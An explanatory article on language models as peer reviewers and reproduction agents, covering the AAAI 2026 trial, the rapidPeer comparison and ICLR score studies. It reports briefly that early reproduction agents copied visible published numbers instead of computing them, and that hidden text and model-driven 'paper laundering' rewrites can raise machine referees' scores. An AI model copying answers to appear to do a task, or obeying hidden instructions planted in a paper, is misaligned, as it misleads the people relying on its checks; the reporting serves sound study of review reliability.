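# AI referees and automated reproduction as checks on AI-generated research

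## What it takes to check a research paper

In peer review, specialists judge a research paper before a journal publishes it or a conference accepts it. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now do part of this work. Some write whole reviews, while others search a paper for mistakes or repeat the computations behind a published result to see whether they get the same numbers. Researchers use the same models to write papers, so a model may check work that a model helped produce. The value of such a check depends on its accuracy and on whether the checker tends to miss what the author missed.

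### What referees do, and what they leave out

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs a major AI research conference, and its rules for the 2027 edition (AAAI, 2026) show the usual parts of peer review. Three reviewers read each paper. If their reviews are negative enough, the conference rejects the paper without giving the authors a chance to respond. Otherwise, the paper gets more reviewers, for up to five reviews in all. The added reviewers cannot see the earlier reviews until they submit their own, presumably to keep their opinions independent. The authors then respond to questions and factual mistakes, and the committee discusses the paper. Reviewers and authors do not learn each other's names. The process produces written comments, usually some numerical scores, and a decision to accept or reject the paper.

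Reviewers mostly work unpaid, and many are graduate students, postdoctoral researchers or junior professors (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). Two groups of reviewers at a medical journal spent an average of only 109 and 117 minutes per manuscript, according to the systematic review *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

A reviewer has to make several different judgements in two hours. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) separates novelty (whether the work is new) and significance (whether it matters) from validity (whether the evidence, methods and reasoning support the claims). A reviewer who knows the field can form a first view of novelty or significance from the abstract and a figure. Validity takes longer to judge because the author knew which result rested on which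 assumption, but that structure was lost when the paper was written as prose, and every reader has to work it out again.

Peer review mostly leaves out code and data. Authors may attach them to an AAAI submission, but reviewers "will not be obliged to consult the supplementary material" (AAAI, 2026). A referee can therefore recommend a paper without opening a data file or running any code, and few are likely to do either in the two hours they have.

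### Rerunning, rebuilding and replication

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) uses a framework for checks that go beyond reading a paper. It first separates checks on the study's original data from checks on new data. Rerunning means running the study's own code on its own data. Rebuilding means writing new code from the paper's description, without the original code, and running it on the same data. Replication tests the claim on new data.

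Suppose researchers report that free school breakfasts raise maths test scores. They compared 300 pupils who got breakfast with 300 who did not, and the breakfast group averaged 4 points more. But the whole difference comes from an error in their code. The data file marks pupils who missed the test with the number 99, and the code treats 99 as a score. Pupils who sat the test averaged 59 in both groups, but 30 more pupils missed it in the breakfast group. Each of those 30 is counted as scoring 40 points above the real average, which makes the breakfast group's average 30 × 40 / 300 = 4 points higher.

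Rerunning the study's analysis gives 4.0 again, so the paper passes. A rerun would have exposed a mistyped table or a missing file, but it repeats the mistake of treating 99 as a score. Rebuilding the analysis from the paper's description is more likely to catch this. A second programmer who reads that the researchers compared pupils who sat the test, and so drops the 99s, gets a difference of zero, which is a reason to investigate. But a second programmer who also treats 99 as a score gets 4.0 and reports success. A replication would give breakfasts to pupils at other schools and test them. Finding no effect would cast doubt on the claim, but would not by itself show whether the cause was a bug, bad luck in the first sample or some difference between the schools.

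All of this is laborious for people, but agents can help. A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to produce text, and developers usually adjust it further using human judgements about which answers are better. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools, for example by opening files and running code. In Kohler and colleagues' system, the agent gets a description of a study's methods, the data, and the results tables with the numbers blanked out. It explores the data, writes a script for each table and fills in the blanks. The numbers are blanked out because, in early versions, agents that could see the published results often just copied them.

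Models that only read papers are either machine referees or error checkers. A machine referee writes a peer review, either alone or as part of a longer pipeline. An error checker looks for specific mistakes without assessing the paper's overall merit.

Scoring an error checker requires knowing which errors a paper contains, and one way to know is to plant them. If a paper contains nine planted errors and the checker finds three, its recall, the share of the errors present that it finds, is one third. If it reports five errors and two are baseless, its precision, the share of its reported errors that are real, is three fifths. Planting errors makes recall easy to compute, but precision is harder because a reported error that matches no planted one may still be a real flaw that was already in the paper.

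### How well human referees do

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) tested human referees in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*. They disguised the origins of three published reports of randomised trials, inserted nine major and five minor errors into each, and sent them, some months apart, to about 600 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a follow-up analysis, reported that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, a recall of roughly 30 percent.

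Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial sorts its participants into groups. More than 60 percent of those who recommended rejection spotted it, compared with fewer than 40 percent of the other reviewers. Reviewers tended to miss errors about the context of a study. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* recounts an older experiment with an invented manuscript, in which 68 percent of the reviewers failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

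Training helped reviewers only slightly. On the second paper, untrained reviewers found an average of 2.13 major errors, compared with 3.14 for those who had used a self-teaching package and 2.96 for those who had attended a one-day workshop. About six months later, the benefit was no longer evident. Cochrane, which compiles evidence on health care, likewise concludes that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

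These figures probably understate what a motivated referee can do. Schroter and colleagues had told the reviewers that the papers were part of a study, and they note that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject a paper. But some reviewers discovered the published originals, realised that the text had been altered, and searched harder, which would have raised the counts. The reviewers also did much better at judging the papers than at finding errors. The papers deserved rejection, and 76 percent of the untrained reviewers recommended rejecting the second one, while finding about two of its nine major errors. Such a referee may help an editor decide, but misses most of the errors that an author or reader would want to know about.

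Even the decisions depend a lot on who makes them. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, picked a tenth of their submissions at random and gave each to two committees that did not know about each other. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) covers the 882 of these papers still under review when the first reviews came out. Both committees accepted 99 of them, and only one committee accepted another 203, or 23.0 percent. If the committees had accepted papers by lottery at the same average rate of 22.7 percent, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1 percent, so there was about a third less disagreement with real reviewing. On average, 50.6 percent of the papers that one committee accepted were not accepted by the other.

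Some of this disagreement is harmless. Area chairs, the senior researchers who turn reviews into a recommendation, had marked many papers as able to go either way, and counting disagreements on those papers as agreement lowers the figure to 16.0 percent. Other disagreements seem more serious. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but they reached opposite conclusions. In four cases, one committee accepted a paper that the conference finally rejected for a flaw it considered fatal, and in two more the committees could not agree on whether a flaw was fatal. The experiment measures only consistency, and committees can be consistent and still be wrong. They can also be inconsistent about a question that has no right answer. In a companion survey, for example, co-authors ranking their own joint papers disagreed with each other about a third of the time.

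The alternative to an AI referee is human peer review, in which reviewers catch about three in ten planted errors. If the same submissions were reviewed a second time, half of the accepted papers would be different.

### Why the work is passing to machines

Submissions are outgrowing the supply of reviewers, who then judge more papers in less time, according to Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. AAAI's 2026 conference received more than 30,000 initial submissions, up from about 15,000 the year before, according to Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. (Verma gives nearly 29,000; the higher number seems to count abstracts.) AAAI kept up by nearly tripling its committee, to over 28,000 people, but Biswas and colleagues list the need to recruit less experienced reviewers among the drawbacks of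 such growth. After early removals, 22,977 papers went to full review with at least two human reviewers each. If those reviewers were about as quick as the BMJ's, the first round alone took more than 80,000 hours.

The growth at arXiv, the server where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers before or without peer review, is easier to connect to AI. According to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), written for arXiv, monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and roughly doubled again in the next two, to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris explains that there used to be an obvious practical limit on how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and that AI tools have put that limit in doubt. On October 1, 2026, arXiv capped the rate at which anyone may submit, as a stopgap.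 It still received about 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

There is little evidence that growth in submissions has made reviewing more random. In 2014, an earlier version of the two-committee experiment at NeurIPS found disagreement on 25.9 percent of 166 papers. Submissions then rose more than fivefold, and the 2021 rate was no higher. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimated the same rate from public scores at ICLR, another machine learning conference, where submissions grew from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025. The estimates range from 20 to 25 percent, with no robust trend. They may be somewhat low, because the same method gave 21.9 percent for NeurIPS 2021, where the measured rate, excluding withdrawn papers, was 26.6 percent. None of these studies counted missed errors, so they can't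 rule out that reviewers have become worse at catching them.

Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, which kept out many unreliable papers before any referee saw them. Ma is worried because AI has reduced that work without comparably reducing the work of checking whether a paper is right. Ma argues that better models would not necessarily restore the balance, because people who profit from producing many papers can keep using worse models, and because one improvement in writing yields many more papers, each of which still has to be checked individually.

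Machine-written reviews are cheap too, costing less than a dollar a paper in AAAI's 2026 trial. Ma argues that automated checks still find too few of the errors to serve as a filter. This dispute is about recall and precision, so measurement can settle it.

A check adds confidence only if it can fail differently from the work it checks, so a checker's accuracy is only part of what matters. In the breakfast study, a second programmer who reads 99 as a score confirms a false result, and a tenth who does the same adds nothing. A checker's agreement is evidence only to the extent that the checker would have disagreed if the author had been wrong. When a language model wrote the analysis and the same model, or one with similar training, referees it, the two may make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict, which is called having correlated errors. Three referees who each find 30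 percent of the errors will together find about 66 percent if their misses are independent (1 − 0.7³), but only 30 percent if they all find the same ones. It is an open question how far models fail differently from the models whose work they check.

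## How machine referees write reports, and how the reports compare with human ones

The largest trial of a machine referee so far took place at AAAI's 2026 conference. Each of the 22,977 papers in full review got one report from a language model in addition to its human reviews. The organisers labelled this report as AI-generated. It contained no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer. Senior committee members could read it when they decided which papers to advance, and authors whose papers advanced could respond to it.

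### One paper's path through the AAAI system

Biswas and colleagues, who built the system, found in early tests that a language model given only a paper's PDF misread equations and tables, which led to errors in its reviews. So a separate text-recognition model first converts the PDF into plain text that spells out the mathematics and the tables. The reviewing model, OpenAI's GPT-5, then gets both the PDF and the text.

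GPT-5 then works through five stages, each with its own instructions and the findings of earlier stages. The first, called "story", covers the problem the paper sets out to solve, the gap in earlier work that the authors claim to fill, and whether the evidence supports their main claim. The presentation stage covers whether a researcher could follow the text. In the evaluations stage, GPT-5 examines the experiments, including the choice of data, the statistics and the rival methods used for comparison. In the correctness stage, it checks equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables. During these two stages, it can write and run short Python programs, so it can try a formula on actual numbers.

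In the last stage, significance, the model can search the web for closely related work. The instructions limit the search to published work from leading venues and exclude preprints. This keeps out unreviewed claims, but the model may also miss very similar work that is still awaiting publication.

The system can run Python, but it can't rerun the study because it gets the paper without the authors' code or data. In the school breakfast example, GPT-5 could confirm that the two reported averages differ by 4 points, but it couldn't find the 99s in the data file.

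After the five stages, GPT-5 combines its findings into a draft with a synopsis, a summary, lists of strengths and weaknesses, and references. It then checks the draft against the paper, flags unsupported claims, factual problems and incomplete citations, and writes a final version. Dividing up the work seems to help, since the full system caught 64 percent of the errors in a planted-error test, compared with 43 percent for a single prompt asking for a review. But the same model writes and critiques the draft, so a misreading in the draft may well survive the critique.

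A smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, made the last check. It looked for reports that revealed the authors' identities, used offensive language, seemed biased or lacked a required part, and the organisers read every report it flagged. It did not have the paper, so it could not check whether a criticism was correct. Biswas and colleagues separately checked the citations in 100 of the reports with a commercial tool, then checked by hand the ones it flagged. They found one faulty citation among 1,356, which named a real paper but gave the wrong conference or journal.

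The system produced all the reports in less than a day. They cost under $1 per paper, or less than about $23,000 for the whole conference, which OpenAI covered by donating computing credits. Biswas and colleagues have not released the exact prompts, because authors could use them to tailor papers to the system or to hide instructions for the model in a paper.

### The survey of authors and reviewers

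The organisers attached an optional questionnaire for authors and committee members to every report, human or AI. Respondents rated statements about the report from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 5,834 responses, 2,009 were about AI reports and 3,825 about human ones. Biswas and colleagues compared average ratings on nine criteria, and the AI reports did better on six. The table shows the AI reports' five largest advantages and the three criteria on which they did worse.

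| Criterion | Difference between AI and human reports |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | 0.61 better |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | 0.54 better |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | 0.49 better |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 better |
| Overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Making technical errors in the report itself | 0.22 worse |
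| Making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

The largest difference is about two thirds of the step from "neutral" to "agree". Overall, 53.9 percent of respondents found the AI reports useful and 20.2 percent did not.

The committee members' answers suggest that the two kinds of report catch different things. Of these respondents, 46.6 percent agreed that the AI report had found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, but 49.4 percent agreed that it had overlooked points a human reviewer would likely have caught, and 14.0 percent disagreed. Only 13.8 percent agreed that the report had altered their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. In the written comments, the most common complaint was weak judgement of a paper's novelty and importance, followed by nitpicking and excessive length. One author, who was otherwise impressed, complained of "exhaustive checklists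 rather than contextual prioritization".

Respondents chose whether to take part, which Biswas and colleagues acknowledge as a possible source of bias. Authors returned only 575 questionnaires about AI reports, so at most 2.5 percent of those reports have a rating from an author. Respondents also knew which report came from a model. Authors may have resented the human reports more because those came with ratings that could lead to rejection. But authors rated the AI reports as more thorough whether their papers were accepted or rejected, which suggests that resentment over rejection does not fully explain the higher thoroughness ratings.

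The pooled averages also mix authors and committee members in different proportions. Authors supplied 65 percent of the responses about human reports but only 29 percent of those about AI reports. If authors rate reviews more harshly than committee members do, this difference alone would make the AI reports look better. When Biswas and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the differences between AI and human reports were smaller among committee members than among authors. Committee members had less at stake, so their ratings are probably the better guide.

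### A comparison with well-paid referees

The AAAI comparison used ordinary conference reviewers. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with stronger human ones from rapidPeer, a service created at the Harvard institute that King directs. It gives academics feedback on a draft before they submit it to a journal. Specialists pick the reviewers, and the service pays them well and tells them that good reviews are likely to bring them more work. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88 percent rated their review's quality as high or very high. The study covers all 124 eligible submissions from 2019 to 2026 and 134 reviews, since ten submissions had two each.

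Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each submission twice. In the "matched" condition, it had the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it had web search and a prompt written for the task. The prompt told Claude to begin with the two or three most important problems and avoid padding, according to 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. These instructions address two of the main complaints from AAAI.

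King and Worthington used a model from another company, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as the judge. It saw each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times (Dolan, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, 2026). The tuned AI review won 132 of the 134 comparisons, and the other two had no winner because the judge's choice changed with the order (EconoTimes, *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons*, 2026). Three former journal editors, who did not know which reviews came from a model, each judged ten pairs and chose the AI review in 26 of the 30 judgements.

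GPT-5.5 also rated the reviews from 0 to 10, and the AI reviews averaged 8.7, compared with 6.0 for the human ones. The gap was widest on the use of sources, where the AI reviews averaged 9.55 and the human ones 4.73, and on figures and tables, where the averages were 7.57 and 2.95. Many human reviewers did not mention the figures. Much of the AI advantage on sources came from web search. Without it, Claude won only 62 percent of the comparisons on that criterion, as 新智元 reports.

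The most informative part of the study tests whether the reviews described the manuscripts accurately. King and Worthington split the human reviews and the matched AI reviews into individual claims and had a model compare each claim with the manuscript, without telling it who had written the review. A claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it, for example if a reviewer complained that there were no robustness checks when the manuscript described some. The model found the claim wrong in 152 of 956 checks (15.9 percent) for human reviews and in 57 of 1,039 checks (5.5 percent) for AI reviews. At least one wrong claim appeared in 64.2 percent of the human reviews and 37.1 percent of the AI reviews.

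The checking model seems to have been reliable on this task. A person reviewed 90 of its verdicts and agreed with 87. In the other three, the model had wrongly faulted Claude. It also caught all 258 false claims that King and Worthington had planted by changing a few words.

This result appears to conflict with the AAAI survey, in which respondents thought the AI reports contained more technical errors than the human ones. Several differences between the studies could explain this. AAAI used an older model on papers full of equations, while most of the rapidPeer papers come from the social sciences. The survey also recorded impressions of whole reports, and a longer report has more room for mistakes even if each statement is more reliable. Finally, King and Worthington did not count mistaken criticisms that nothing in the manuscript contradicts, such as a demand for an unnecessary experiment.

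### Objections to the rapidPeer study

Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, accepts that language models are excellent at reviewing papers and praises the study's many robustness checks. But Erz finds a win rate of almost 100 percent suspicious and relays several criticisms from people who had read the appendix.

Almost all the papers were quantitative, although King and Worthington describe the collection as including purely qualitative studies. If there were only a few of these, we can't learn much from the results about reviews of interpretive work.

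Another criticism is that a language model generated the criteria for comparing the reviews, and nobody checked them against criteria chosen by people. This could have affected the individual ratings, since a list that includes figures and tables, for instance, favours a reviewer who comments on everything. But the choice of criteria doesn't explain why the editors, who judged the reviews as a whole, also preferred the AI ones.

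The third criticism is that the editors may not have been experts on the papers' subjects. This is harder to answer because the editors had not read the manuscripts either. *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026) makes the same objection. An editor who has not read a paper can see that a criticism is clear and specific, but can't easily tell whether it is the one the authors most needed to hear. King and Worthington repeated the comparison with the full manuscript available, and the AI review won at least 132 of the 134 pairs. But GPT-5.5 was the judge again, so no human expert judged the reviews with access to the paper.

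The editors' 30 judgements are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. The study reports that the editors agreed with each other 80 percent of the time, so they presumably all judged the same ten pairs. Their reported 87 percent agreement with GPT-5.5, which 新智元 presents as a striking sign that the AI judge shared their views, may only reflect how often they preferred AI reviews. If GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in every pair, its agreement with the editors would equal the share of their votes that went to AI reviews, which was 26 out of 30, or 87 percent.

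Li also objects to having one model judge another's work, arguing that AIs think alike. King and Worthington tested the simplest version of this worry by having Claude rewrite the human reviews in an AI style without changing their arguments. The rewritten reviews still won no comparisons, and their average rating fell slightly, from 5.93 to 5.87. The AI reviews also won all 44 comparisons between reviews of similar length. So style and length probably don't explain the result. But these tests can't rule out that Claude and GPT-5.5 agree about which criticisms are worth making and undervalue the same kinds of insight.

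Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, finds the result more convincing but dislikes the word "dominate". Turner argues that the study covers only the part of reviewing that helps authors improve their papers, and that an accountable person should still decide what to publish. The study's design supports the first point, since rapidPeer asked its reviewers for helpful suggestions and told them not to focus on whether a paper suited a particular journal.

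Even the claim about helping authors goes somewhat beyond the evidence. King and Worthington did not measure whether papers improved more after an AI review than after a human one, or what would happen if many journals switched to AI reviewing, which could narrow the range of views that authors hear.

### Two journals with different answers

Two 2026 comparisons from medical journals had opposite results. According to King and Worthington's summary of a study of 119 articles at BMJ Open, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. *Just Ask the Model* reports that the AI reviews in the same study gave less attention to interpretation and originality, which resembles the AAAI respondents' main complaint.

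In the other study, the AI reviews scored higher. Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, took 40 manuscripts submitted to a cardiology journal, half of them accepted and half rejected. They collected the 77 original human reviews and generated 41 more with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Two investigators rewrote all 118 in a common format to disguise their origin, and two editors scored each review from 0 to 2 in seven areas. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the human ones 11.4.

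Zancanaro and colleagues count the AI reviews as better than the human ones on five of seven measures, namely focus, balance, suggestions, precision and conclusiveness. The AI reviews also scored higher on comprehension of the manuscript, a difference they call modest even though it meets their statistical threshold. Politeness showed no clear difference. The models' recommendations matched the journal's decisions about as often as the human reviewers' did.

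The studies may disagree because they measured different things. The BMJ Open study looked at which points the reviewers raised, while the cardiology editors scored qualities such as balance and the clarity of the recommendation. A model can score well on those qualities by writing a complete, orderly report every time, even if it raises a narrower range of points. Zancanaro and colleagues also kept the weak human reviews because editors receive such reviews. That makes sense for comparing AI reviews with what journals usually get, but it doesn't show how they compare with good human reviews.

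An early result from the BMJ group fits this explanation. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues had an editor rate 25 AI reviews and 10 human reviews of five submissions on a standard quality form. One of the models' largest advantages was on comments about writing, organisation, tables and figures, where they averaged 3.72 out of 5 and the human reviewers averaged 1.80. The evidence is weak because it comes from only five papers and one editor, but the models again scored well when an editor rated reviews on a form.

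Authors know their own papers better than an editor does, but they have given conflicting judgments of human and AI reports. Li cites a study by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness, whereas at AAAI authors preferred the AI reports on most criteria. Li points out that AAAI did not require authors to answer the AI reports point by point, as journals usually do. Authors can more easily appreciate a long list of minor suggestions when they are free to ignore most of it. Li also concedes that authors may favour whichever review asks them to do less.

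### Why a preferred report can still be wrong

Suppose two referees review the breakfast study. The first writes two well-organised pages, suggesting a longer follow-up, a clearer figure and six relevant papers to cite. The second writes three sentences and asks in one of them how the analysis treated pupils who missed the test. An editor would probably prefer the first review, which might be more useful for improving the text. But only the second could lead the authors to discover that a coding error produced their result.

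Reading the manuscript might not help the editor, because the error is in the code and the manuscript does not mention it. The first referee could also pass King and Worthington's accuracy check, since every statement in that review may be true. Their check tests the claims a reviewer made about the paper and leaves out whatever the reviewer missed, so it is close to a measure of precision but does not measure recall.

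A model can do much better at writing reviews that a judge prefers than at finding planted errors. In the rapidPeer study, the judge, GPT-5.5, preferred Claude Opus 4.8's reviews in every decided comparison. But in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 found only 52 of 100 planted errors, while GPT-5.5 found 71.

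## Whether machine referees' scores track the quality of a paper

The AI reports at AAAI contained comments but no score, so the survey there couldn't show whether a model can identify which papers deserve acceptance. A referee can make useful comments on a paper and still misjudge it as a whole. ICLR requires reviewers to score each paper and publishes their reviews. In 2026 many ICLR reviewers submitted reviews written by a model, so researchers can compare AI scores with human scores for the same papers.

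### Predicting which papers a conference accepts

Baumann and colleagues analysed all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026. Detection software had labelled 21 percent of the reviews as AI-generated. For 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, they averaged the human scores and the AI scores separately, then tested how well each average predicted whether the conference accepted the paper.

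The measure was the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half. Random scores have an AUC of 0.5, and scores that put every accepted paper above every rejected one have an AUC of 1. The human scores reached 0.822 and the AI scores 0.710.

Part of this gap may come from the number of reviews. ICLR papers had about four reviews each, so a typical paper in the comparison probably had one AI review and three human ones. An average of three scores is less noisy than a single score. The area chairs could also see all these scores when they made their recommendations, so both the human and the AI scores helped produce the decisions they appear to predict, but there were fewer AI scores.

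Conference decisions are also a noisy standard. In the two-committee experiment at NeurIPS, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, and one committee's yes-or-no decisions would predict the other's with an AUC of only about 0.67. A committee's numerical scores would probably do better, because they also separate clear acceptances from borderline ones. Still, 0.710 is better than the comparison with 0.822 suggests.

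Baumann and colleagues write that no ground truth for paper quality exists, and they mention an earlier analysis that found no correlation between reviewers' scores and the later citations of accepted papers. They use this point against the claim that AI reviewers are less biased than humans, but it also limits their own test, because the committee may be wrong when an AI score disagrees with it.

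### Generous scores

Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers. They told the models to keep "incredibly high standards" and defined a score of 4 as just below the threshold for acceptance, 6 as just above it and 8 as a clear acceptance. GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude 6.1, while the human average was 4.3.

Subtracting three points from every AI score would correct for the scores being too high, but it would not change how they rank the papers, which is the harder problem. The AI scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with the human scores but 0.49 with each other, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The models therefore agreed to some extent about the papers, but they were mostly not scoring what the human reviewers scored.

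A second study of the same conference, *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026), found a much stronger relationship for one model. Three models without web access reviewed 50 ICLR 2026 submissions in the version that the conference's reviewers had seen.

| Reviewer | Average score, accepted papers | Average score, rejected papers | Correlation with the human average |
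|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 6.41 | 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.00 | 8.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.95 | 7.86 | 0.13 |
| Human reviewers | 5.18 | 3.65 | |

Llama gave almost every paper an 8, so no correction can recover a ranking from its scores. GPT-5 was also generous, but it tended to score accepted papers higher than rejected ones. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, its AUC is about 0.75, compared with 0.87 for the human average. These are close to the figures from the larger study. Fichtl and colleagues collected the papers after the conference had announced its decisions, so GPT-5's scores could not have influenced them.

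Small samples probably don't explain the whole difference between correlations of 0.62 and 0.15. A measured correlation of 0.62 from 50 papers is compatible with a true value between about 0.4 and 0.8, and one of 0.15 from 60 papers is compatible with a true value between about −0.1 and 0.4. The models and prompts also differed. Fichtl and colleagues gave their models the conference's reviewing guidelines and had them write the review one field at a time, which may have helped. A result for one model and prompt may not hold for another.

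*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. Most models gave higher scores than the humans, by as much as 2.4 points for Llama-3.3-70B on the NeurIPS papers, but GPT-5.4 scored the ICLR papers about half a point lower. The choice of papers may partly explain GPT-5.4's lower scores. About three quarters of the ICLR 2025 papers in the sample had been accepted, a far higher share than at the conference itself, and a model that gives nearly every paper a 6 looks harsher on a sample of good papers.

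### The comments hold up better

Fichtl and colleagues also checked whether the models raised the same concerns as the human reviewers. They used GPT-5.5 to split each review into separate concerns, and a model then matched the weaknesses in one review with those in the others. On the ICLR papers, GPT-5's reviews covered 52 percent of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised, while a single human review covered 27 percent of those that the paper's other reviewers raised.

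Much of this advantage comes from length, since GPT-5 raised a median of 36 concerns per review and the humans 11. When Fichtl and colleagues limited every review to the number of weaknesses that an average human reviewer raises, GPT-5's criticisms overlapped with human ones about as much as another human reviewer's would, even though its scores were 2.5 points too high on average. It covered 46 percent of the concerns classed as essential and 12 percent of the minor ones.

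The study also includes 31 papers from the journal Nature Communications. They can't show whether scores track quality, because the journal's reviewers don't give scores and it publishes reviews only for accepted papers. GPT-5's coverage was lower for these papers, at 33 percent, but so was the human figure, at 14 percent.

In this study, the models requested further experiments or analyses more often than the humans did, and clarifications or changes to the text less often. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that nearly all the models criticised clarity less often than human reviewers did, and several criticised reproducibility more often. An author who gets only AI reviews may therefore get many requests for extra experiments and little warning that the argument is hard to follow.

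### How alike the reviews are

One reason to ask several people to review a paper is that they notice different things. Baumann and colleagues tested whether AI reviews have this variety by turning each review into a list of numbers with an embedding model, which gives similar lists to texts with similar content and wording. They then scored the similarity of the lists for pairs of reviews, with 1 as the maximum.

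In the 60-paper experiment, AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for human reviews. AI reviews of different papers were also more alike, averaging 0.646 for GPT-5.1 and 0.553 for Claude, compared with 0.470 for human reviews. The models often reused questions that would fit almost any paper. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7 percent of the papers, while the most common phrases in the human reviews appeared in fewer than 1 percent.

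The difference was much smaller among reviews submitted to ICLR. Across different papers, AI-generated reviews had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for all other reviews. With a gap of that size, a random pair of AI reviews would be more alike than a random pair of other reviews only about 58 percent of the time.

Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that using a single prompt made the reviews in their experiment more alike. But they point out that the ICLR reviewers presumably used many prompts and models, and that the effect appears in all 21 of the conference's subject areas. The effect is larger when they compare only the weaknesses and questions, so standard phrases in the summaries can't be the whole cause. Because the detection software may have mislabelled some reviews, they also checked its labels against authors' complaints about AI-written reviews.

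These checks make it fairly certain that AI reviews resemble each other more than human reviews do. The reviews may share opinions or only a style, since a model's habits of phrasing also appear in its criticisms. Two reviews can both include a question about how a method handles something but refer to quite different problems. Baumann and colleagues concede that their measure does not directly capture the variety of arguments. A better test would split the reviews into concerns, as in the Fichtl study, and count how often the same concern appears in two AI reviews.

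### Raising the score by rewriting the paper

A score that tracks quality should not change much if the research stays the same. Baumann and colleagues tested this with what they call paper laundering. They gave a model the text of a paper and an AI review of it, and told the model to rewrite the paper for a higher score. The model had to keep all the figures and tables and could not run new experiments. An AI reviewer then scored the new version. Each rewrite cost about $0.25.

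Automatic rewriting raised the 60 papers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on the 10-point scale, across every combination of four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. The increase was statistically significant in nearly all of the 24 combinations, so it does not depend on one prompt. As a rough comparison, it is about half the 0.87-point gap between GPT-5's scores for accepted and rejected papers in the Fichtl study.

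The rewritten papers received higher scores even though their evidence had not changed and some edits had made the claims worse by adding interpretations that the experiments did not support. The rewrites also contained more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and more words of emphasis, such as "robust" and "strong". A clearer paper may deserve a higher score, and Baumann and colleagues agree that AI can improve an author's writing, but they say that these rewrites were aimed at the AI reviewer's preferences and that no person checked them.

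Only models scored the rewrites, so the experiment does not show that human reviewers would have resisted them. Baumann and colleagues worry most about scale, because a trick that works on one human reviewer may fail on the next, whereas the same rewriting method raised scores from all three models. The method also made the papers more alike, raising the average similarity between their abstracts and introductions from 0.497 to 0.529. If conferences relied on AI scores, authors would have a reason to write in whatever style the models score highly.

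Text hidden in a paper can also sway machine referees, as Li and colleagues confirmed.

### Choosing between research proposals

A score for a finished paper combines judgements of whether the work is sound and whether it was worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied something closer to the second judgement by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, before anyone had carried out the research.

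Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher strongly preferred one proposal, with high confidence and a gap of at least two points. Scores from researchers outside that person's discussions favoured the same proposal an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose it 60 percent of the time, and the other models did no better than guessing.

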